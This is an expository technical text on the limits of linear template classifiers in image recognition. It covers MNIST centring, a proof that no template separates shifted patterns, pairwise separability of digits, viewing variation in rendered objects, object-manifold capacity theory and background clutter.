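In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe how they prepared MNIST. They started from NIST's black-and-white digit images, which have no paper texture or shading. They scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box without changing its proportions, which removed most differences in size. The scaling also smoothed the outlines, which is why MNIST has any grey pixels. They then placed each digit's centre of mass, the average position of its ink, in the middle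 of a blank 28 × 28 pixel field. This removed most differences in position. It also left at least 384 of the 784 pixels blank in every image, so no background can interfere with the digit.

The digits still differ in slant, stroke width and style. They are also slightly misaligned, because the centre of mass depends on how the ink is spread. Two 9s of the same height can sit at different levels if one has a larger loop. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, notes that support vector machines and nearest neighbours make fewer errors when the digits are centred by bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains all the ink, rather than by centre of mass.

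No writer contributed to both the training and the test images. High test accuracy therefore cannot come from learning the handwriting of particular people.

### What a shift does to a template

The slightly smudged vertical stroke from the 3-by-3 example scored 4.2 for "1" and −1.6 for "0". If the stroke moves one column to the left, most of its ink lands on pixels with a weight of −1 in the template for "1", and the score for "1" falls to −3.3. The score for "0" rises to 2.4 because the ink has left the centre pixel, which has a weight of −4. The label changes to "0", although the stroke has the same shape.

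Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a similar weakness. LeCun and colleagues point out that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two identical shapes can be large if they are misaligned.

Training on shifted strokes cannot always fix the template, because for some pairs of patterns no choice of weights works for every position. An example with five pixels proves this.

### A proof on a ring of five pixels

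In this example, a row of five pixels wraps around, so ink shifted off the right end reappears at the left. Pattern A is 11000, with two inked pixels side by side. Pattern B is 10100, with a blank pixel between the two inked ones. Each pattern has five possible positions.

| Shift | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11000 | 10100 |
| 1 | 01100 | 01010 |
| 2 | 00110 | 00101 |
| 3 | 00011 | 10010 |
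| 4 | 10001 | 01001 |

Suppose one template, with weights w₁ to w₅, scores all five images of A above some threshold t and all five images of B below it. Let W be the sum of the five weights.

1. Across the five images of A, each pixel has ink exactly twice. The five scores therefore add up to 2W, and their average is 2W/5.
2. The same is true of B, so its average score is also 2W/5.
3. Every score for A is above t, so the average for A must be above t.
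4. Every score for B is below t, so the average for B must be below t.

The same number cannot be both above and below t, so no such template exists. Giving each pattern its own template does not help, because choosing the higher of two scores is the same as subtracting one template from the other and comparing the score of the resulting single template with a threshold.

Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 3*, give this argument for images of 16 pixels, four of them inked, and credit it to Geoffrey Hinton. Minsky and Papert (1967) had already proved a more general theorem in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*. It covers any collection of pixel rearrangements that can be combined and undone, and that can move any pixel to the place of any other. If a linear rule has to give the same answer before and after every such rearrangement, it can only check whether the number of inked pixels is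 above or below some limit. This is why the two patterns in the proof need the same amount of ink. A template could separate 11000 from 11100 in every position by giving each pixel a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at 2.5.

Real digits do not wrap around the edge of the image, but the contradiction also arises without wrapping. In a straight row of four pixels, 1100 and 0011 together cover each pixel once, and so do 1010 and 0101. The two scores for the first pattern therefore have the same sum as the two scores for the second, and the same contradiction follows.

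The proof rules out perfect separation, but a template can still do better than chance. With weights of 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0 and a threshold of 2.5, it gets seven of the ten ring images right: all five images of B and two of A. Seven is the maximum for any template on this ring. A template can beat chance by more on shifted digits, because they differ in the amount of ink, and a 1 usually has less ink than an 8 wherever it is in the image.

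The proof applies only to linear rules. A nearest-neighbour program that had stored all ten ring images would label them all correctly, but it needs examples in every position. The image 11000 differs from its shifted copy 00110 at four pixels and from 10100 at only two, so a program that had stored only 00110 and 10100 would mislabel it.

### Straightening the digits

To test how much alignment matters, we can use a second version of MNIST in which LeCun and colleagues corrected the slant of each digit. Their program finds the main axis of the ink, then slides the rows of pixels sideways until this axis is vertical. The table compares three classifiers on both versions. The gaps are measured against LeNet-5, which had an error rate of 0.95% on the ordinary digits when trained without altered copies.

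| Classifier | Error, ordinary digits (%) | Error, straightened digits (%) | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.0 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| MLP, 300 hidden units | 4.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

Straightening the digits removes about a third of the linear classifier's gap and almost two-thirds of the nearest-neighbour gap. The classifiers are the same kind before and after, so the gaps shrink because of how the images were prepared. The linear classifier's 7.5-point gap on MNIST was measured on digits that a program had already straightened, and it would be larger without that step.

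The size of straightening's effect is less certain than the table suggests. The straightened images were also cropped to 20 × 20 pixels, which may have improved the centring. The starting errors may also be too high. LeCun and colleagues list a second nearest-neighbour result on unprocessed digits, from Kenneth Wilder at the University of Chicago, with an error rate of only 3.09%. One of the linear models that Xiao and colleagues trained had an error rate of 8.6% on the ordinary digits. This is close to the 1998 result for straightened digits, so a different training method can make about as much difference as straightening.

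The MNIST web page also lists results for nearest-neighbour programs that tolerate more and more misalignment.

| Nearest-neighbour method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Straightened, noise removed, blurred | 1.73 |
| The same, allowing shifts of 1 pixel | 1.33 |
| The same, allowing shifts of 2 pixels | 1.22 |
| Tangent distance, 16 × 16 pixels | 1.1 |
| Non-linear deformation of edges | 0.52 |

The first three rows are Wilder's and differ only in the permitted shift. Allowing a shift of two pixels removes more than a quarter of the remaining errors, even in a centred dataset.

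Tangent distance goes further by treating two digits as close if they differ only by a small distortion. When a digit slowly rotates, grows or thickens, its pixel values change smoothly and trace out a curved surface in the space of all possible images. LeCun and colleagues explain that the method approximates this surface with a flat plane around each image and measures the distance between planes instead of between images.

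The last method in the table makes fewer errors than LeNet-5, although it compares edges instead of raw pixel values. So on MNIST, most of the nearest-neighbour accuracy gap seems to come from small misalignments that a better distance measure can correct for.

### How much one pixel reveals

Because the digits are centred, a single pixel can be very informative. The middle of the image usually has ink in a 1 and is usually blank in a 0. David Robinson compared pairs of digits this way in *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (2017), and the Fashion-MNIST project then cited his comparison as evidence that MNIST is too easy.

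*Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021), a blog post, measures how accurately a single pixel can tell two digits apart. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, it fits a separate classifier to every pixel, keeps the pixel that does best on the training images, and tests it on new ones. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best pixel separates 0 from 1 with 99% accuracy, and accuracy is at least 90% for 15 pairs. The hardest pair is 3 and 5, at 76%.

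These results depend on the digits being centred. On the five-pixel ring, each pattern puts ink on any given pixel in two of its five positions, so no single pixel helps tell the patterns apart. If digits were equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, one pixel would similarly reveal little more than how much ink each digit tends to use.

Telling all ten digits apart takes more than one pixel. The MNIST web page lists an error rate of 7.7% for boosted stumps, which add up weighted votes from many single-pixel tests. The error rate falls to 1.53% when each vote comes from a 17-leaf tree, which can test several pixels in sequence. Each test still refers to a fixed position in the image, so these more accurate models also benefit from centring.

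### Which digits a template can separate

For two digits, a linear classifier in effect has one template and one threshold. Hajnal (2025), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, investigated whether any template can separate two digits without a single error. Ordinary training cannot settle this, because a failure to find such a template does not prove that none exists. Hajnal instead wrote one inequality per training image and gave them all to a solver:

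- w·x + b ≥ 1 for every image x of the first digit
- w·x + b ≤ −1 for every image x of the second digit

Here w·x is the template score and b is the bias. The solver either finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities or proves that none exist.

In the training set, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are perfectly separable. The exceptions are 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9. The digits 0, 1 and 6 are separable from each of the other digits individually. But no digit is separable from the other nine together, so no template picks out all the 0s and nothing else.

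For 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, a single grid of weights can separate about 12,000 training images by different writers without error. The same 38 pairs remained separable when Hajnal added the 10,000 test images. Each of these pairs therefore has a template that perfectly separates both the training and test images, but training might not find it.

In the test set alone, all 45 pairs of digits are separable. Hajnal attributes this to the set's small size, since a template has to fit fewer images with the same number of weights.

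Separability is also a strict standard, because a single 4 that looks like a 9 can make the whole pair inseparable even if a template classifies thousands of others correctly. Some MNIST digits are ambiguous, including several of the 82 that LeNet-5 got wrong after training with altered copies. The seven inseparable pairs, like the ring proof, are therefore compatible with high accuracy.

### Digits that move

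The most direct test would be to shift the MNIST digits at random and retrain the linear classifier, but no published result for this seems to exist. The closest comes from *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2020), whose dataset represents each digit as a sequence of numbers. The paper adds 36 to 60 extra points to each sequence, moves the digit to a random position, changes its scale, and adds noise and a steady slope. It smooths some of the noise to make it easy to confuse with the digits.

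*Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) gives the accuracies of the four original models:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 32 |
| MLP | 68 |
| Gated recurrent unit, a network that processes the sequence step by step | 91 |
| Convolutional network | 94 |

The linear model trails the convolutional network by 62 points, compared with about 11 on ordinary MNIST. It still beats random guessing (about 10% with ten digits), which is consistent with the ring proof.

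However, position is only one of several differences between the two datasets. Noise, scaling, slope and the smaller size of MNIST-1D could also lower the linear model's accuracy. The 62-point gap is consistent with a large effect of position but does not measure that effect. Experiments that vary an object's position and pose separately can measure it better.

### Shuffling the pixels

A different experiment shows that a linear classifier does not use information about which pixels are next to each other. If the pixels of every training and test image were shuffled in the same random way, each image would look like scattered dots and a person could no longer recognize the digits. A linear classifier trained on the shuffled images would do exactly as well as before.

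A linear classifier's score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight, so the order of the pixels does not matter. If the pixel at row 14, column 14 moves to row 3, column 20 in every image, its weight can move with it and every image keeps its score. Nearest neighbours also stay the same, because the distance between two images is a sum over pixels. A decision tree can test the same pixel at its new position.

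The MNIST-1D paper tests this by shuffling the values in its signals. The linear model and the MLP performed about the same as before, while the accuracy of the convolutional network and the gated recurrent unit fell by about 38%. Whether that means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy, both networks ended up in the fifties, below the MLP's 68%. Their filters and step-by-step processing rely on related values being next to each other, and the shuffle separated them.

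A linear classifier that scores 91% on MNIST does not use the fact that strokes are continuous or that a 0 encloses a hole. It needs only a reliable relationship between the pixel value at each position and the label, and rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way preserves that relationship.

Shuffling each image's pixels differently would destroy the information in their positions and leave a classifier only the amount of ink to use. Random shifts are a milder case. Moving a pattern one place to the right on the five-pixel ring rearranges the pixels, and each image gets its own rearrangement. Minsky and Papert's theorem covers both shifts and shuffles because both rearrange pixels.

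### Fashion-MNIST, centred but harder

Centring on a blank field only partly explains why MNIST is easy. All the classifiers in the next table do worse on Fashion-MNIST, although Xiao and colleagues prepared its clothing pictures in a similar way. They trimmed the plain edges from each photograph, scaled the longer side of what remained to 28 pixels and centred it on the canvas. This is in effect centring by bounding box, the kind that suits template methods best.

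| Classifier, from Xiao and colleagues | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 10 | 87.3 | 79.8 | 7.5 |
| Linear support vector machine | 92.9 | 83.9 | 9.0 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 97.3 | 89.7 | 7.6 |

The opaque kernel method loses about as much accuracy as the two transparent methods, so most of the extra difficulty affects all three. Measured against the kernel method, the linear classifier's accuracy gap grows only from 4.4 to 5.8 points, and in log-odds it shrinks from 1.01 to 0.51. The increase is larger against better reference models, but the linear classifier's accuracy stays above 80%, about twice its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

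For clothes, a single pixel gives at least 90% accuracy on 33 of the 45 pairs of classes, more than twice as many as for digits. Trousers and sneakers have such different outlines that one pixel separates them with 99% accuracy. But the hardest pair, coat and shirt, reaches only 67%, compared with 76% for 3 and 5. A ten-way classifier has to tell each garment from its closest lookalike, so a few very similar classes can lower its accuracy even when most pairs are easy.

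*Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the more complex shapes and textures of clothing. The paper does not test this explanation, but the logic-gate results support the part about texture. Reducing every pixel to black or white lowered those networks' accuracy far more on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, so the grey levels inside a garment matter much more than those inside a digit.

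The linear classifier does even worse on Kuzushiji-MNIST, although its Japanese characters are centred. Centring gives the pixels a common frame of reference, but a template also requires images of the same class to have ink in roughly the same places.

### Where aligned images are realistic

MNIST is a fair test for tasks in which the images arrive cropped, scaled and centred, such as reading digits. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* describes a commercial cheque reader that processed several million cheques a day. LeCun and colleagues call isolated digits "an excellent benchmark" for comparing methods of shape recognition, while noting that recognising them is only one of many problems in a practical system. The designer of such a machine needs to know how accurately the classifier reads centred digits.

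But the cheque reader used convolutional networks, so its success does not show that templates would have been accurate enough. The argument for a transparent classifier is strongest when the accuracy gap is small and errors do little harm, or when people need to check how the classifier assigned each label.

People who provide handwriting samples sometimes do much of the aligning themselves. When LeCun and colleagues began their research on character recognition, they collected 1,200 digits from 12 friends, who wrote each character in a box. Several recognition programs soon exceeded 99% accuracy, and the team abandoned the dataset as too easy. Printed forms with boxes can make real recognition tasks easier in the same way.

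In other tasks, a program first has to find and cut out each digit, and its mistakes count toward the overall error rate. The badly cut postal-code digits, for example, were damaged before any classifier received them. Accuracy on MNIST leaves out this step, so it can be much higher than the accuracy of the complete system.

Accuracy also depends on who wrote the digits. In a NIST competition that preceded MNIST, many entrants had error rates below 1% on held-out digits from the training collection, which census workers had written. High-school students wrote the official test digits, and the same programs did much worse on those.

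## Variation within a class: position, scale, pose and shape

MNIST's preprocessing removed most differences in the digits' position and size. Photographs usually aren't preprocessed this way. A car can be on the left or right of the picture, near or far, facing the camera or side-on, in sunshine or shade, and the correct label is still "car". A van and a sports car also share that label, although they look different from every angle.

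Within-class variation has two sources. Viewing variation comes from the camera and the scene, which change the same object's position, scale, rotation, pose and lighting in the image. Individual variation comes from the members of the class, which differ in shape and markings even in the same pose. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, also list the two separately. They imagine a world without viewing variation, in which an object produces exactly the same image at every encounter. A program there could easily recognize an almost unlimited number of objects by storing one image of each and looking for an exact match.

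### Counting templates

Suppose every noticeably different view of an object needs its own template. An object that can appear in ten noticeably different horizontal positions then needs ten templates. If it can also appear in ten vertical positions, it needs 100, one for each combination. Each further factor with ten values multiplies the number by ten, so d independent factors need up to 10ᵈ templates.

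| Factors that vary | d | Templates for one object |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 1 | 10 |
| … and vertical position | 2 | 100 |
| … and scale | 3 | 1,000 |
| … and rotation in the image plane | 4 | 10,000 |
| … and rotation in depth (turning away from the camera) | 5 | 100,000 |
| … and direction of the light | 6 | 1,000,000 |

These numbers are for a single car. A class with 100 noticeably different cars could need 100 million templates. A nearest-neighbour classifier in effect uses its training images as templates. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and ImageNet has about 1,300, so they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible views.

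The true number is lower because some views can share a template. A plain ball looks the same however it turns, and a blurred template can cover several neighbouring positions, although it also fits more of the wrong shapes. Ten values per factor is also arbitrary. For example, an MNIST digit in its 20 × 20 pixel box could sit in 81 places in the 28 × 28 field. But the total grows exponentially with the number of factors, whatever the number of values.

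A convolutional network avoids part of this multiplication by using the same filters at every position. If it learns a shape in one position, it does not have to learn it again in the other 99, which would reduce the 100,000 templates for five factors to 1,000. This helps only with position. Convolutional networks have no built-in mechanism for scale or rotation and have to learn to tolerate them from examples (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016, *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*).

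### From 102 classes to two

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, showed that a simple classifier can do well on photographs if the views of the objects vary little. They started with Caltech-101, at the time a standard benchmark of 9,144 photographs in 101 object classes and one background class. Guessing gets less than 1% right, and the best published systems scored a little over 60%.

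Their own classifier had no mechanism for tolerating changes in position, size or pose. They called it "V1-like" because it imitates V1, the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex. It works in five steps:

1. Convert the photograph to grey, shrink or enlarge it so that its longer side is 150 pixels, and even out the local contrast.
2. Apply 96 fixed filters at every position. Each responds to edges or stripes with one of 16 orientations and one of six widths.
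3. Set negative responses to 0 and responses above 1 to 1, then even out the results again.
4. Blur each filter's output and reduce it to 30 × 30 values, which gives 86,400 values per photograph.
5. Compress these values into principal components and give them to a linear classifier.

The filters are fixed formulas and the later steps are mostly weighted sums, so this classifier counts as transparent in the weaker sense. The next table compares it with a linear classifier on the grey pixel values.

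| Classifier on Caltech-101 | 15 training images per class (%) | 30 training images per class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw pixels | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| V1-like | 61 | 67 |

The V1-like classifier matched or beat the best published systems. Pinto and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was responsible, and an earlier paper, *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, had found evidence for this. It averaged all the photographs in each class. A person could still recognize many of the classes from these averages, because most objects were near the centre, in a typical pose and with little around them. Objects that varied widely in position and pose would have averaged to an almost even grey. The photographers had therefore removed much of the variation that preprocessing removed from MNIST.

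To test the classifier with more variation, Pinto and colleagues rendered images of cars and planes from a handful of three-dimensional models per class. Each image showed a model at a random horizontal and vertical position, size, rotation in the image plane and rotation in depth, and the team widened the range of all five step by step. With 100 training images per class, accuracy fell quickly and eventually reached 50%, the same as guessing. It fell slightly faster in a version with boats and animals added.

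The V1-like classifier scored 61% on a benchmark with 102 classes but failed on a task with two. The number of classes cannot explain this, since fewer classes should make a task easier. A classifier can also use the background in Caltech-101, where it often differs between classes, but not in the rendered pictures, where it was unrelated to the class.

### Seven levels of variation

LeCun, Lowe and colleagues replied to the 2008 study in *Object Recognition, Computer Vision, and the Caltech 101*. They objected that it could give readers the impression that computer vision researchers had overlooked the problem of position, scale and pose. They also expected many existing methods to cope "fairly well" with simple synthetic tests, according to Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues. Pinto's group ran such tests in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks* in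 2011.

The 2011 study compared five published methods with the V1-like classifier and a "Pixels" baseline, a linear classifier with one weight for each of the 22,500 grey values in a 150 × 150 pixel image. The task was to tell cars from planes. Each class had five three-dimensional models, 150 training images and 150 test images. Each object appeared in front of a randomly chosen photograph of a natural scene. The next table gives the range of each viewing factor at the seven levels.

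| Level | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Scale | Rotation in the image plane | Rotation in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 15° | 15° |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30° | 30° |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 30% | 45° | 45° |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | 40% | 60° | 60° |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75° | 75° |
| 6 | 60% | 120% | 60% | 90° | 90° |

In the 2008 study, a 100% change in position moved the object far enough that it no longer overlapped its original position, and a 100% change in scale was a factor of two.

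All five published methods had clearly beaten the Pixels baseline on Caltech-101. On the rendered pictures, several fell below the V1-like classifier, and some fell below Pixels. The accuracies are reported only as curves, without exact values. Only Mutch and Lowe's method, from *Object class recognition and localization using sparse features with limited receptive fields*, clearly beat both baselines. It starts with edge filters similar to those of the V1-like classifier, then alternates between matching small templates and keeping only the strongest match in each neighbourhood. A small shift of the object often leaves the strongest match unchanged, which gives the method a tolerance to shifts that the V1-like classifier lacks.

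Pinto and colleagues repeated the comparison at level 3 with four changes, one at a time:

- a new set of car and plane images
- 450 training images per class instead of 150
- animals and boats instead of cars and planes
- all four classes together

The ranking of the seven methods stayed almost the same across these tests. The rank correlation between pairs of tests averaged 0.95, where 1 means an identical order, and was never below 0.86. These controls support the ranking, but they do not show that accuracy stayed the same, because all the methods could have improved together with 450 training images.

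The team also tried to distinguish individual faces, but had to use narrower ranges of variation. Faces have nearly the same three-dimensional structure, so changing the view can easily alter the pixels more than changing the person. One method that did reasonably well on cars and planes was no better than Pixels on faces. A classifier can therefore tolerate more viewing variation when the classes differ more.

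### From no gap to a large one

A later experiment by Kheradpisheh and colleagues tested both a template classifier and modern convolutional networks, so it shows how the accuracy gap changes with viewing variation. They rendered airplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships at variation levels 1 to 7. They trained a linear classifier on the grey pixel values, with 300 images per class at each level. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the outputs of eight networks that had already been trained on large photograph collections.

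On a plain grey background, the pixel classifier and almost all the networks labelled every test image correctly at levels 1 and 2, so there was no accuracy gap. At level 7, the pixel classifier scored only 30%, where guessing would score 20%, so its chance-adjusted accuracy fell from 100 to 12.5. Almost all the networks kept roughly the same accuracy at every level, so the gap at level 7 was probably more than 50 percentage points.

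The number of classes, the resolution, the background and the number of training images were the same at every level, so the increase in the gap comes from viewing variation. The size of the gap at level 7 is less informative, because the networks had also been trained on extra photographs. A network trained only on the 1,500 rendered images would probably have done worse.

### Which changes of view are hardest

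Rotation in depth is the hardest change for both people and convolutional networks to handle. *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation Make Object Recognition Harder* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016) compared four factors, using some image sets in which only one factor varied and others in which one stayed fixed while the rest varied. Scale was the second hardest, followed by rotation in the image plane, and position was by far the easiest.

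Template classifiers seem to differ from deep networks in which kinds of variation they tolerate best. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, Ratan Murty and Arun (2017) chose changes in size, position and rotation that altered the images by comparable amounts. Deep networks tolerated the changes in size and position better than the rotations, as did neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain. Simple representations close to the pixels did not show this order.

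The 2011 study by Pinto and colleagues indirectly suggests that variation in position is especially hard for simpler methods. They adjusted their scales so that each factor changed the pixels by about the same amount at a given level. Then they fixed one factor at a time and chose a level for the others that made the task neither too easy nor too hard to compare the seven methods. They used level 2 when rotation in depth was fixed and level 6, the highest, when position was fixed. Removing the variation in position apparently made the task much easier for most of these methods.

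If this is right, position and rotation in depth affect the accuracy gap differently. Rotation in depth is difficult for both kinds of classifier, so some of its effect cancels out in the gap. A change in position lowers the template classifier's accuracy a great deal and the convolutional network's very little, so nearly all of its effect widens the gap. But no experiment seems to have measured the gap separately for each factor.

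### Differences between individuals

These experiments provide little evidence about individual variation. Kheradpisheh and colleagues had about 16 computer models per class and drew the training and test images at random from the same collection. With 300 training images per class, almost every car in the test images was also in the training images. The perfect score at level 1 shows that a template classifier can handle 16 familiar cars in a fixed view, but the classifier could still fail on a car with a new shape.

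Centred datasets give some idea of the effect of individual variation, because their preparation removes most differences in position and scale. On the centred Japanese characters of Kuzushiji-MNIST, the linear classifier is still 31 points below the published record. Much of this gap probably comes from the different ways people write the same character. Some may also come from similarities between different characters, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

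Individual variation also has no natural unit of measurement. A researcher can rotate a car by 15° or 30°, but can't adjust the difference between a van and a sports car in such simple steps, so it is hard to run the same kind of controlled experiment.

### Object manifolds

Geometry explains why templates handle viewing variation poorly. An image with N pixels is a point in a space with N dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. As an object moves or turns, its image changes and the point follows a path. When several factors vary, the paths form a surface. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, call the set of all possible images of one object its manifold.

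A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, so it can tell two objects apart in every view only if their manifolds lie entirely on opposite sides. In pixel space, manifolds are usually too curved for this. For example, when a bright dot moves across a row of three pixels, its images are 100, 010 and 001. The path through these images bends, since the midpoint of a straight line from the first to the last would have half a dot at each end and none in the middle. The second and third images are also equally far from the first in pixel distance, although the dot has moved twice as far in the third.

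DiCarlo and Cox computed the manifolds of two faces under mild changes in pose, position, scale and lighting, using images of 120 × 120 pixels (14,400 dimensions). They compare the result to two sheets of paper crumpled up together. The sheets never pass through each other, because no image shows both faces, so the pixels contain enough information to tell the faces apart. But no flat cut can separate the sheets. Passing the images through a simulated bank of 500 edge filters, similar to the V1-like classifier, left the manifolds just as tangled.

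The five-pixel ring from the shift proof is a small example of tangling, since patterns A and B share no images but their images have the same average. More generally, *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) notes that linear separation depends only on the manifolds' convex hulls. A manifold's convex hull contains every weighted average of its images, and two hulls can overlap even when the manifolds do not touch.

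### How radius and dimension limit a template

The theory of manifold capacity quantifies this limit. It concerns whether one template can separate P objects into two randomly assigned groups in every view of every object. *Neural population geometry* (2021) describes capacity as the critical number of separable manifolds per neuron. For a classifier that works on raw pixels, each pixel takes the place of a neuron.

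Without any variation, each object is a single point, and the capacity is 2. A template with N weights can then separate up to about 2N objects. The opposite extreme is an object that can vary without limit in D independent directions. The capacity for this case follows in four steps:

1. If a template's score changed along one of these directions, a large enough variation would push the object over the threshold. The score must therefore stay constant in all D directions.
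2. Each direction puts one condition on the weights. P objects impose P × D conditions, which leaves N − PD dimensions for telling the groups apart.
3. In those remaining dimensions, each object is a single point again, so the template can separate up to 2(N − PD) objects.
4. Setting P = 2(N − PD) and solving for P gives P = N / (D + ½).

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) give the same limit in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. They also show that if each object consists of M unrelated images, the template can separate at most about 2N/M objects. The next table applies these formulas to images of 1,000 pixels.

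| Variation of each object | Objects that one template can separate |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| Unlimited, 1 direction | 667 |
| Unlimited, 5 directions | 182 |
| Unlimited, 20 directions | 49 |
| Unlimited, 80 directions | 12 |
| 100 unrelated images | 20 |

Real objects vary in many directions but only by limited amounts. If a manifold's radius is small compared with the distance between manifolds, the manifold behaves almost like a single point, and its dimension hardly matters. As the radius grows, the capacity falls towards its limit for unbounded variation.

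*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extended the theory to manifolds of any shape. The position of the best boundary depends on at most one "anchor point" per manifold, and this point moves when the other objects or the grouping change. The anchor points collected over many groupings give the manifold an effective radius, which is how widely they scatter relative to the distance between manifold centres, and an effective dimension, which is how many directions they spread across. A manifold that occupies many dimensions has about the same capacity as a ball with that radius and dimension.

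These limits come from an idealized model with many objects and randomly positioned manifolds. Real manifolds often share directions, since moving any object to the left changes the pixels in a similar way. Cohen and colleagues adapted the theory to account for these correlations before applying it to photographs.

### Photographs and digits in pixel space

Cohen and colleagues measured the effective radius and effective dimension of class manifolds for sets of 50 ImageNet classes, at the pixels and after each layer of AlexNet. Each manifold contained about a tenth of one class's photographs, selected for low variability, but it still combined viewing variation, individual variation and background. The radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8 in the last feature layer, and the dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20. The same network with random weights produced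 very little of this reduction, so most of it came from training.

They then assigned the photographs to classes at random and repeated the measurements. A flat boundary in pixel space separated the real ImageNet classes about as badly as the random ones. In the last layers, the capacity for the real classes was about ten times the capacity for the random ones.

MNIST digits are very different from arbitrary collections. According to the same theory, a template with 784 weights can separate about 1,568 randomly labelled images, and the limit for MNIST is even lower because many of its pixels are almost always blank. Yet Hajnal's templates perfectly separate most pairs of digits, with about 12,000 training images per pair, nearly eight times as many. This is possible only because the images of each digit are similar in pixel space.

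In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues shifted or sheared single photographs by controlled amounts. Each manifold came from one photograph, so it varied only in view. The ratio of the capacity in each network's last layer to the capacity at the pixels grew faster than the amount of variation and reached almost 100 at the highest level. Capacity is not test accuracy, but the result agrees with the one for rendered cars and planes, where a trained convolutional network's advantage over raw pixels also grew as the view varied more.

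### Whether more training images would help

A hundred pictures of cars cannot cover five viewing factors, so in 2008 Pinto and colleagues tested whether the V1-like classifier failed because it had too few examples. They increased its training images from 100 to 1,530. At the fourth level of variation, on a background of random noise, accuracy rose by only 2.7% (presumably percentage points). They concluded that too little training was not the reason for the failure.

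This conclusion is reasonable for a linear classifier. More examples help training find the best template, but they cannot help it find a good one if none exists. The linear classifier on CIFAR-10 is similarly limited, since it cannot fit even its training photographs.

The test is much weaker evidence about nearest neighbours. Spread over five factors, fifteen times as many images make the grid of examples only about 1.7 times finer in each direction (1.7⁵ is roughly 15). That is far from full coverage. Each of the 2011 ranges is six times as wide at level 6 as at level 1, so covering level 6 with regions the size of level 1 takes 6⁵, or 7,776, regions for every car. A nearest-neighbour program might eventually succeed with enough images, but the number it needs grows as fast as the number of templates.

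More images also make linear classification harder, because the template has to work for all of them. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) predicts that the effective dimension of a set of sample images grows with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 to 1,530 images would then raise the dimension by about 60%, which is far less than the fifteenfold increase in images but would still make the classes harder to separate.

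Making altered copies of training images takes less effort than collecting new ones. The copies clearly help flexible models such as the MLP of Bachmann and colleagues. A linear classifier has less to gain, because its single template for each class cannot fit the variation that shifted copies add. Nearest neighbours could use the copies but would have to store and search all of them.

Simple copying also cannot produce some kinds of variation. A program can shift, resize or rotate a photograph within the image plane, but it cannot show the other side of a car, because the photograph does not contain those pixels. It cannot turn a sports car into a van either. To cover rotation in depth and differences in shape between individual objects, a simple classifier needs new photographs or three-dimensional models.

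## Background clutter

In most photographs, the background fills more pixels than the object does. The object covers about 36% of the image in the average ImageNet class, and grass, walls, furniture and other objects fill the rest. In MNIST, the pixels around the digit are blank.

Clutter is background that varies independently of the class. A linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight, whatever it shows, so a hedge behind a car contributes to the score for "car" in the same way as the car's door.

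### Background as noise in the score

Suppose an image x is the sum of an object s and a background b. Its score from a template w is then

w·x = w·s + w·b.

The first term depends on the object. The second varies between images for reasons unrelated to the class, so it acts as noise. Its variance is w′Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the background pixels. Σᵢⱼ measures how strongly pixels i and j vary together, and w′Σw is the sum of wᵢ × wⱼ × Σᵢⱼ over all pairs of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself. In a real photograph, the object hides the background behind it, so b is zero at the pixels the object covers.

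Suppose a template has 100 weights of 1 and each background pixel has a standard deviation of σ. If the pixels vary independently, only the 100 pairs of a pixel with itself contribute to the variance of the score. Each adds σ², so the variance is 100σ² and the standard deviation is 10σ. If all the pixels brighten and darken together, all 10,000 pairs contribute σ², and the standard deviation is 100σ. Each pixel varies as much as before, but the noise in the score is ten times as large because the fluctuations add up instead of mostly cancelling.

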